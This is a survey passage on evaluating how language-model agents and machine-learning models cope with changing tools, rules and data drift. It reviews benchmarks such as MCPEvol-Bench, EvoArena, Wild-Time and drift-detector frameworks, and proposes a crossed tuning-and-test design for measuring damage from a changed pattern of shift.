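Software tools change often. Many agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which servers offer tools to language models. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, monitored remote servers from 1,869 code repositories every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. They also traced 515 servers through 9,273 published versions, an average of 18 each. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%.

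For the benchmark, Liu and colleagues had a language model revise the code of 123 servers with 1,272 tools. It could make 11 types of revision, such as adding a tool, removing a parameter or rewriting a description. Twelve models attempted 201 tasks with the original tools, again after three rounds of revisions, and again after five. Another model graded how well they completed each task on a scale from 1 to 10.

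A smaller test used older versions of 50 real servers. These are the scores of the three strongest models:

| Model | Original tools | After five simulated rounds | Real servers, current version | Real servers, older version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | 7.40 | 7.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | 7.33 | 6.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | 7.56 | 6.63 |

Liu and colleagues take the last two columns as confirmation that revisions also cause problems in practice. But among the real versions, agents did worse with the older tools than with the newer ones. Real updates may have improved the tools. The tasks may also favour the versions Liu and colleagues designed them for, which would lower scores on both simulated revisions and older releases.

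An agent in this benchmark also doesn't need to notice a change, because it starts each task with the current tool descriptions. It can still fail when the description is correct, as it did in a task to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tool, the agent entered the city names and got every train. Entering the city names would still have worked after the change, but the revised description also mentioned station codes, so the agent looked some up, searched between just two stations and missed the other trains.

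Planning errors and errors in interpreting results each rose by about 35% after the revisions, while badly formed calls didn't increase significantly. Adding tools lowered scores the most, and removing them had little effect. A memory module raised GPT-5.4's score on the most revised tools from 6.24 to 6.71, about halfway back to its original level.

### Remembering when each rule applied

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoArena*, tested agents on sequences of related tasks in which conditions change from one step to the next. The benchmark has three parts:

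- Terminal-Bench-Evo has 89 command-line tasks in four or five versions each. In one, the goal is always to publish a web page on the same port, but the deployment method, file location, permissions and branch policy change along the way.
- SWE-Chain-Evo has 50 sequences of 5 to 15 programming tasks from the histories of 12 software projects. After each task, the project moves on with the correct solution, even if the agent failed.
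- PersonaMem-Evo has 505 questions about preferences that users reveal in long conversations. A user might enjoy hard hikes, avoid them after an injury and later prefer gentle walks.

Many memory systems keep only the latest state, which can cause a failure that Xu and colleagues call state collapse. In a case they describe, a new permission rule overwrites one that still applies to an older release. If someone then returns to that release, the agent has neither the old rule nor a record of when it was valid.

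Their remedy, EvoMem, adds a history to an existing memory:

1. When new information revises an existing entry, save the old and new contents together with the time, the reason, a short summary and the supporting evidence. Information that only adds to the memory needs no such record, or "patch".
2. Keep every patch, even after later revisions.
3. For a new task, retrieve relevant entries from the latest memory and the most relevant patches, and put both into the context.

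Xu and colleagues tested eight models with and without EvoMem. Step accuracy is the share of individual tasks or questions solved. For the command-line and preference tests, sequence accuracy is the share of sequences without any mistake. For programming, it is the average share of a sequence completed before the first failure. All figures are averages in per cent:

| Test | Step accuracy | With EvoMem | Sequence accuracy | With EvoMem |
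|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 43.6 | 46.0 | 21.5 | 27.6 |
| Programming | 27.9 | 28.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Preferences | 47.3 | 49.0 | 40.0 | 43.2 |

Solving several tasks in a row is harder than solving one even if nothing changes, so the low sequence accuracy doesn't prove that change itself was the problem. The comparison with EvoMem is more informative, because its gains were modest on single steps and larger on sequences. The gain was especially large for GPT-5.5, which completed 45.5% of the command-line sequences with EvoMem and 31.8% without it. However, EvoMem reduced GLM-5.1's accuracy on preferences from 50.4% to 47.5%.

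In a further analysis of preferences, EvoMem added 5.2 points on questions about how a preference had changed over time, but slightly reduced accuracy on conflicts between preferences. A history of preferences can supply the missing evidence, but the agent still has to decide which preference applies.

### Adjusting how often to check

The agent may also face a change in how often its rules change, which is a volatility shift. A search for direct tests of whether agents adjust their checking in response found none. The four benchmarks change the environment but don't test a change in the pattern:

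| Benchmark | What changes | Kind, frequency and order of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Learn2Play Bench | Surface details before each attempt, in half of the games | Fixed: new details every time, under the same rules |
| AdaExploreBench | The hidden rule, during the task | Fixed: one change per episode, always a replacement and a reversal |
| MCPEvol-Bench | The tools, between runs | Revisions vary in kind, but each run uses one fixed version |
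| EvoArena | Workflows, code or preferences, between steps | Changes vary in kind, but agents don't face a deliberate switch from one pattern to another |

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) adds changing conditions to a grid game and also tests them separately from other difficulties, such as noisy observations. This measures how the presence of changes affects agents, but not what happens when the changes become more or less frequent.

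Some indirect evidence comes from *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), in which language models repeatedly choose between options and receive rewards. It fits their choices with a simple learning rule that moves the estimated value $V$ of an option towards each new reward $r$:

$$V_{new} = V_{old} + A\,(r - V_{old}).$$

The fitted learning rates $A$ were between 0.09 and 0.33. At $A = 0.1$, an estimate from before a change still has 35% of its weight after ten new rewards, compared with 3% at $A = 0.3$. The models also strongly favoured whichever option had looked better so far, so they would be slow to discover that another had improved. These results don't test whether an agent with a low learning rate in a stable task would raise it if changes became more frequent.

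A calculation shows what such an adjustment could be worth. Suppose an agent rechecks a tool's interface every 50 calls. Developers revise the interface at random times, once every 1,250 calls on average. A call that uses an outdated interface is wasted but produces no error message, and a check costs as much as one wasted call. If $\lambda$ is the number of revisions per call and $n$ is the number of calls between checks, the cost per call is roughly

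$$\frac{\lambda n}{2} + \frac{1}{n}.$$

The first term counts wasted calls, since a revision goes unnoticed for half an interval on average. The second is the cost of checking. The sum is smallest at $n = \sqrt{2/\lambda}$, which is exactly 50 here. Then revisions become ten times as frequent, once every 125 calls. The table gives the costs per 1,000 calls:

| Calls between revisions | Calls between checks | Wasted calls | Cost of checks | Total |
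|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 125 | 50 (unchanged) | 176 | 20 | 196 |
| 125 | 16 | 61 | 63 | 124 |
| 125 | 5 | 20 | 200 | 220 |

(The formula would give 200 wasted calls in the second row. The table corrects for intervals with more than one revision, where the same call would otherwise count twice.)

If the agent keeps its old checking schedule, it wastes almost nine times as many calls. Checking ten times as often uses up even more calls overall. The best interval shrinks only by a factor of the square root of ten, from 50 calls to about 16. If outdated calls produced clear error messages, the agent could recheck immediately and the schedule would matter much less.

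The agent could detect the new frequency from its own checks. About 4% of checks find a revision at the old rate, and 33% do at the new rate. Finding revisions in three out of ten checks would favour the new rate over the old by about 48 to 1. But the agent needs a record of those findings, which a memory that stores only the current interface doesn't have. EvoMem's patches include times, so an agent could use them to estimate how often the interface changes, although Xu and colleagues used them only to recover earlier information.

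## How to test robustness to a changed pattern of shift

When tool revisions became ten times as frequent, the old checking schedule's overhead rose from 40 to 196 calls per 1,000. The best schedule for the new rate would have had an overhead of 124, so the faster revisions account for 84 of the 156 extra calls and the outdated schedule for the other 72. Someone who saw only the 40 and the 196 might attribute the whole increase to the outdated schedule.

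Average accuracy under shift also doesn't show why a system did poorly. A low average can mean that the new data are hard for any model, that the system relied on the old pattern, or that it recovers slowly.

### Difficulty, damage and recovery

Let $a_{ij}$ be the average accuracy of a system tuned under pattern $i$ and tested under pattern $j$. When the pattern changes from $i$ to $j$, its accuracy falls by

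$$a_{ii} - a_{ij} = \underbrace{(a_{ii} - a_{jj})}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{(a_{jj} - a_{ij})}_{\text{damage}}.$$

The difficulty is the part of the fall that would remain even with the right tuning, and it is negative if the new pattern is easier. The damage is the part that the right tuning would have avoided.

Measuring recovery requires a stream that switches from pattern $i$ to pattern $j$ at some time $s$. Let $d(t)$ be the accuracy of a system tuned for $j$ minus that of the system tuned for $i$, averaged over a short window around time $t$. With a tolerance of $\epsilon$, the recovery time is

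$$\min\{h : d(t) \le \epsilon \text{ for all } t \ge s + h\}.$$

Suppose one system is 20 points behind for 100 steps and then catches up, while another stays 2 points behind for all 1,000 steps of the test. Both are 2 points behind on average. If recovery means getting within 1 point, the first system recovers after 100 steps, while the second doesn't recover during the test.

A system can also appear to recover because old conditions return. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) compares four forms of drift and finds a smaller loss under recurring drift, because the old concept returns for part of the period after the drift.

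### Measuring adaptation over time

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, made it easier to study natural drift by collecting five dated datasets with six tasks. In the main test, a model trains on data from before a certain date and predicts later data. A second test updates the model at each time step and evaluates it on the next few. These are the main results for ordinary training (ERM), with accuracy in per cent except where marked:

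| Task | Held-out data from the training period | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Sex of a student in a yearbook portrait | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use in a satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Category of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Field of a research paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 |

None of the other 12 methods was consistently more robust than ERM. Yao and colleagues chose only datasets with gradual shifts and a substantial drop in accuracy, so the table doesn't indicate how common such drops are.

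The yearbook results suggest that the drops in accuracy attributed to distribution shift also depend on how difficult the test portraits are. Models trained on portraits from before 1970 were more accurate on portraits from 1991–96 than on those from 1981–86, although the later portraits were further from the training period.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, try to separate difficulty from failure to adapt. Let $A(t, \tau)$ be the accuracy at time $\tau$ of a model trained at time $t$. They compare it with the same method trained at time $\tau$:

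$$g(t, \tau) = \frac{A(t, \tau)}{A(\tau, \tau)},$$

with a maximum of 1. They then define three measures:

- The Temporal Adaptation Score (TAS) is the older model's average accuracy over the next $n$ periods, divided by the average accuracy of models trained in those periods.
- The Stability Horizon is the largest $h$ for which $g(t, t+h) \ge \delta$.
- The Drift Horizon is the number of periods until a running total exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. Each period adds the size of the change in the model's accuracy since training, minus a small allowance $\epsilon$, and the total never drops below zero.

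One model's accuracy on yearbook portraits was 99% in its own period, around 1970, and 77% in later periods. Its TAS was about 90%, so retrained models would have reached about 86% on the later portraits. Of the 22 points lost, roughly 13 came from harder portraits and 9 from the model being outdated.

The results for satellite images show how the measures can disagree:

| Method | Accuracy, same year | Accuracy, later years | TAS | Stability Horizon, years | Drift Horizon, years |
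|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on each new year | 32.5% | 27.1% | 75.9% | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 30.8% | 26.8% | 80.1% | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| ERM | 31.9% | 25.7% | 74.6% | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| CORAL | 30.9% | 24.8% | 74.2% | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| MoCo with a streaming classifier | 32.8% | 21.3% | 63.4% | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| A-GEM | 16.2% | 6.9% | 42.9% | 1.7 | 6.3 |

Fine-tuning was the most accurate method in later years, but Synaptic Intelligence, which limits changes to important weights, had the highest TAS. TAS compares each method's performance with its own performance after retraining, so a method that does poorly in both cases can score well. For example, a model that always guessed at random would have a TAS of about 100%.

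The Stability Horizon depends on $\delta$, which was 0.6 here, so a model counted as stable even after losing 40% of the attainable accuracy. Under the formula, a model can also fail for three years, work again in the fourth when old conditions return, and still have a horizon of at least four years.

The Drift Horizon uses plain accuracy, so it still can't separate the difficulty of the data from the damage caused by shift, and even an improvement can trigger it. The test followed each model for at most six years and recorded a 7 if the measure had not been triggered by then. Fine-tuning received a 7 for eight of its ten starting years. Iovine and colleagues interpret the similar averages as a common limit on adaptation, but the averages may be similar only because the test stopped after six years.

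None of the three measures gives a recovery time. They also compare models from different dates but don't measure whether the pattern of drift changed between those dates.

### Do the most accurate models decay fastest?

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) compared neural architectures on yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023 and research papers from 2000 to 2025. For every period $i$, they trained a model on all the data up to that point, then tested it on each period $j$. The results form a matrix $M_{ij}$. The "decay" is the average of the diagonal entries ($i = j$) minus the average of all entries for later test periods ($j > i$).

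The table gives results for four of the 21 portrait models. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy, so the last column divides the decay by the model's original lead over guessing:

| Model | Accuracy, latest training year | Accuracy, later years | Decay, points | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| ConvNeXt-S, pretrained | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
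| Small network without image structure | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| DINOv3-S, pretrained | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the models with the best initial accuracy are often the least robust. This is true when decay is measured in percentage points, but the large convolutional network was still the most accurate in later years. The small network lost the fewest points, but it started close to guessing and so had little accuracy to lose. It lost a larger share of its lead over guessing than the large network did.

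The decay also depends heavily on the training cutoff. Convolutional networks trained on portraits up to 1944 lost 16.7 points on later years, while those trained up to 1978 gained 5.3. A growing gap in time from the training data can't explain a gain, so the 1978 portraits were probably harder than later ones.

Robustness also varied between tasks. The pretrained language model DeBERTa-v3 had the smallest decay of all the models tested on reviews, but on research papers it lost 6.5 points, about twice as much as most others.

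The matrix compares training and test periods but doesn't identify the pattern of drift in either. For example, averaging over all five-year-old models combines decades of slow change with decades of fast change.

### A crossed design

To measure the damage from a changed pattern, a tester can cross the patterns themselves:

1. Choose several patterns and generate separate tuning and test streams for each, using the same pool of data.
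2. Tune the system under each pattern, then fix its settings, such as the window length. The system can still learn from the stream.
3. Test every version under every pattern.
4. Compare each result with that of the version tuned for the test pattern.

The following accuracies are invented:

| | Tested under slow drift | Tested under fast drift |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned under slow drift | 90% | 70% |
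| Tuned under fast drift | 86% | 80% |

When drift speeds up, the first version loses 20 points. Ten of those points are due to the added difficulty, because even the version tuned for fast drift reaches only 80%, and the other ten are damage. When drift slows down, the second version improves from 80% to 86% but still suffers 4 points of damage, which a before-and-after comparison would miss.

A third system, tuned only under slow drift, might adjust its own window and score 88% under slow drift and 78% under fast drift. It is not the best under either pattern, but it is within 2 points of the best version under both. This comparison uses the best available system as the reference. Comparing a system only with other versions of itself has the same flaw as TAS, because a system that guesses loses no accuracy when the pattern changes.

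Using the same pool of data makes it easier to change one aspect of the pattern at a time. For the roadside camera, the same images of fog and rain can appear in four-day spells or on alternate days, which changes only how often the weather switches. *SDDMO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for optimisation problems, defines drift signals that a tester could swap in the same way, including random jumps, periodic jumps and periodic gradual change.

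### Tuning on the test pattern

A developer who tunes a method separately for each test would report 90% under slow drift and 80% under fast drift. Both figures are correct, but they leave out the 10 points lost when the method is tuned for one pattern and tested on another. That loss matters because nobody can tune a deployed system for a pattern that hasn't occurred yet.

Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, studied this problem for models that learn new classes in stages. They tuned each method on one dataset and tested it on another. Across more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading methods failed to reproduce their reported performance. But the number of stages and the classes per stage stayed the same, so this stricter test didn't change the pattern of shift. A test could change it by tuning on ten stages of ten classes each, then testing on one stage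 of 50 classes followed by five stages of ten classes each. Both set-ups are already used in the paper.

Methods that adapt without labels have a similar problem. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) found that some recent methods did worse than older ones when developers couldn't use test labels to choose settings. The only selection strategies that worked consistently well used some supervision, such as a few labelled test images or the pretraining data.

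In *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024) tuned agents on only the first part of their lifetime. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk for the first half of its lifetime and run for the second. They chose its settings using a period equal to about 1% of that lifetime, which contained only walking. The robot learned to walk faster than with standard settings, but learned almost nothing after the switch to running.

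The switch may not be the only cause of the deterioration. In a pole-balancing task where the rules never changed, agents tuned on the first 1% of their run also got worse later. Short tuning periods tended to favour high learning rates, which help at first but can do harm over a long run. To isolate the effect of the switch, a tester would also need a comparison robot that keeps walking for the whole run.

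### Knowing when the data drifted

A crossed design needs streams whose pattern of shift is known, and few real datasets meet that requirement. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* points out that researchers often take falling accuracy as proof of drift, although noise or a poor model can also lower accuracy.

High accuracy doesn't prove adaptation either. A rule that repeats the previous example's true label reached 85.3% on a dataset of electricity prices, while a classifier with a drift detector reached 81.2%. On a dataset of forest types, the figures were 95.1% and 88.0%. Neighbouring examples in these datasets often have the same label, so repeating it works well.

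On poker hands, the trivial rule scored higher, 74.5% to 62.0%. Hands from a shuffled deck shouldn't drift, but a widely used version of the dataset lists them in an unexplained order. If Koh used that version, the volatility shifts found in poker hands may come from that order.

Synthetic streams have known change points, but the changes can be unrealistically small. *CaDrift* (2026) measured how far the distribution moved in several streams. The distance mostly stayed below 0.1 in popular synthetic streams, while real streams varied much more. CaDrift's generator produces larger changes, closer to those in real data.

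Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, add artificial drift to real data. They shuffle a dataset to remove any existing drift, pick a random point in its second half and alter the examples after it. A detector's alarm counts as correct if it comes between the start of the drift and a deadline after the drift ends. They tested 14 detectors on seven datasets, with 50 runs for each kind of drift.

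Their main score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of alarms that are correct and the recall $R$ measures how reliably the detector finds real drifts. The table gives the average scores of five detectors for abrupt drift:

| Detector | High values of a feature removed | Features reordered | One class made rarer | One class relabelled as another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
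| Seed | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ADWIN | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| GMA | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| ABCD(X) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

ABCD(X) monitors only the inputs. It detected drift almost perfectly when the features swapped places, but was useless when only the labels changed. A developer who tested it on one kind of drift could badly misjudge it. GMA found nearly every drift, but more than nine in ten of its alarms were false.

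The framework also measures detection delay as a fraction of the time allowed, but only for the drifts that are detected. A detector that misses nine drifts in ten but finds the other very quickly would therefore have an excellent delay score, so Cerqueira and colleagues recommend reading that score together with recall.

Gradual drift was generally harder to detect than abrupt drift in the real datasets, but often easier in the synthetic streams. On the synthetic SEA stream, for example, Seed scored 0.46 for abrupt drift and 0.63 for gradual drift. The scoring rule may raise the scores for gradual drift, because the time allowed for detection includes the whole transition. In the electricity data, a detector had 2,500 examples to find an abrupt drift and 5,000 to find a gradual one, so a random alarm was twice as likely to count as correct when the drift was gradual.

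Cerqueira and colleagues tuned each detector on the six datasets it wasn't being tested on. This avoids tuning on the test data, but both sets of data contain the same kinds of drift. Each run also contains only one drift, so the test can't include a volatility shift (a change in how often drift occurs). A tester could add more drifts and shorten the intervals between them, say from 5,000 examples to 1,000. The deadline for detecting a drift would also have to be shorter than the current 2,500 examples, or one alarm could count for several drifts.

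### What existing benchmarks vary

None of the following benchmarks tests every pattern against every other:

| Benchmark | Kind of shift | Frequency | Order | Does the pattern differ between tuning or training and test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild-Time (Yao and colleagues) | Gradual shifts in six real tasks | Not controlled | Chronological | Only if it happened to change over time |
| Drift Happens (Holzinger and Colletti) | Natural shifts in three real datasets | Not controlled | Chronological | Only if it happened to change over time |
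| Drift-detector framework (Cerqueira and colleagues) | Four kinds, abrupt or gradual | One drift per run | Not varied | No: new dataset, same kinds of drift |
| Learning in stages (Cha and Cho) | New classes | Same number of stages | Classes shuffled | No: new dataset, same set-up |
| Walking, then running (Mesbahi and colleagues) | A new task | One switch | Fixed | Yes: no switch during tuning |
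| Continually Changing Corruptions | Pairs of image corruptions | Three speeds | Three orders | In kind, for RDumb: tuned on other corruptions |
| MetaShift | New surroundings at several distances | No sequence | No sequence | In kind: new surroundings |
| The four agent benchmarks | Details, rules, tools, code or preferences | No deliberate switch | No deliberate switch | No deliberate change |
| Binary sequences (Genewein and colleagues) | Not varied | Several rules for change points | Several rules for change points | Yes, in the test from halving to random lengths |

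Continually Changing Corruptions would be the easiest benchmark to turn into a crossed design. A developer could tune each method at one of the benchmark's three speeds, test it at all three, and repeat this for the other two.
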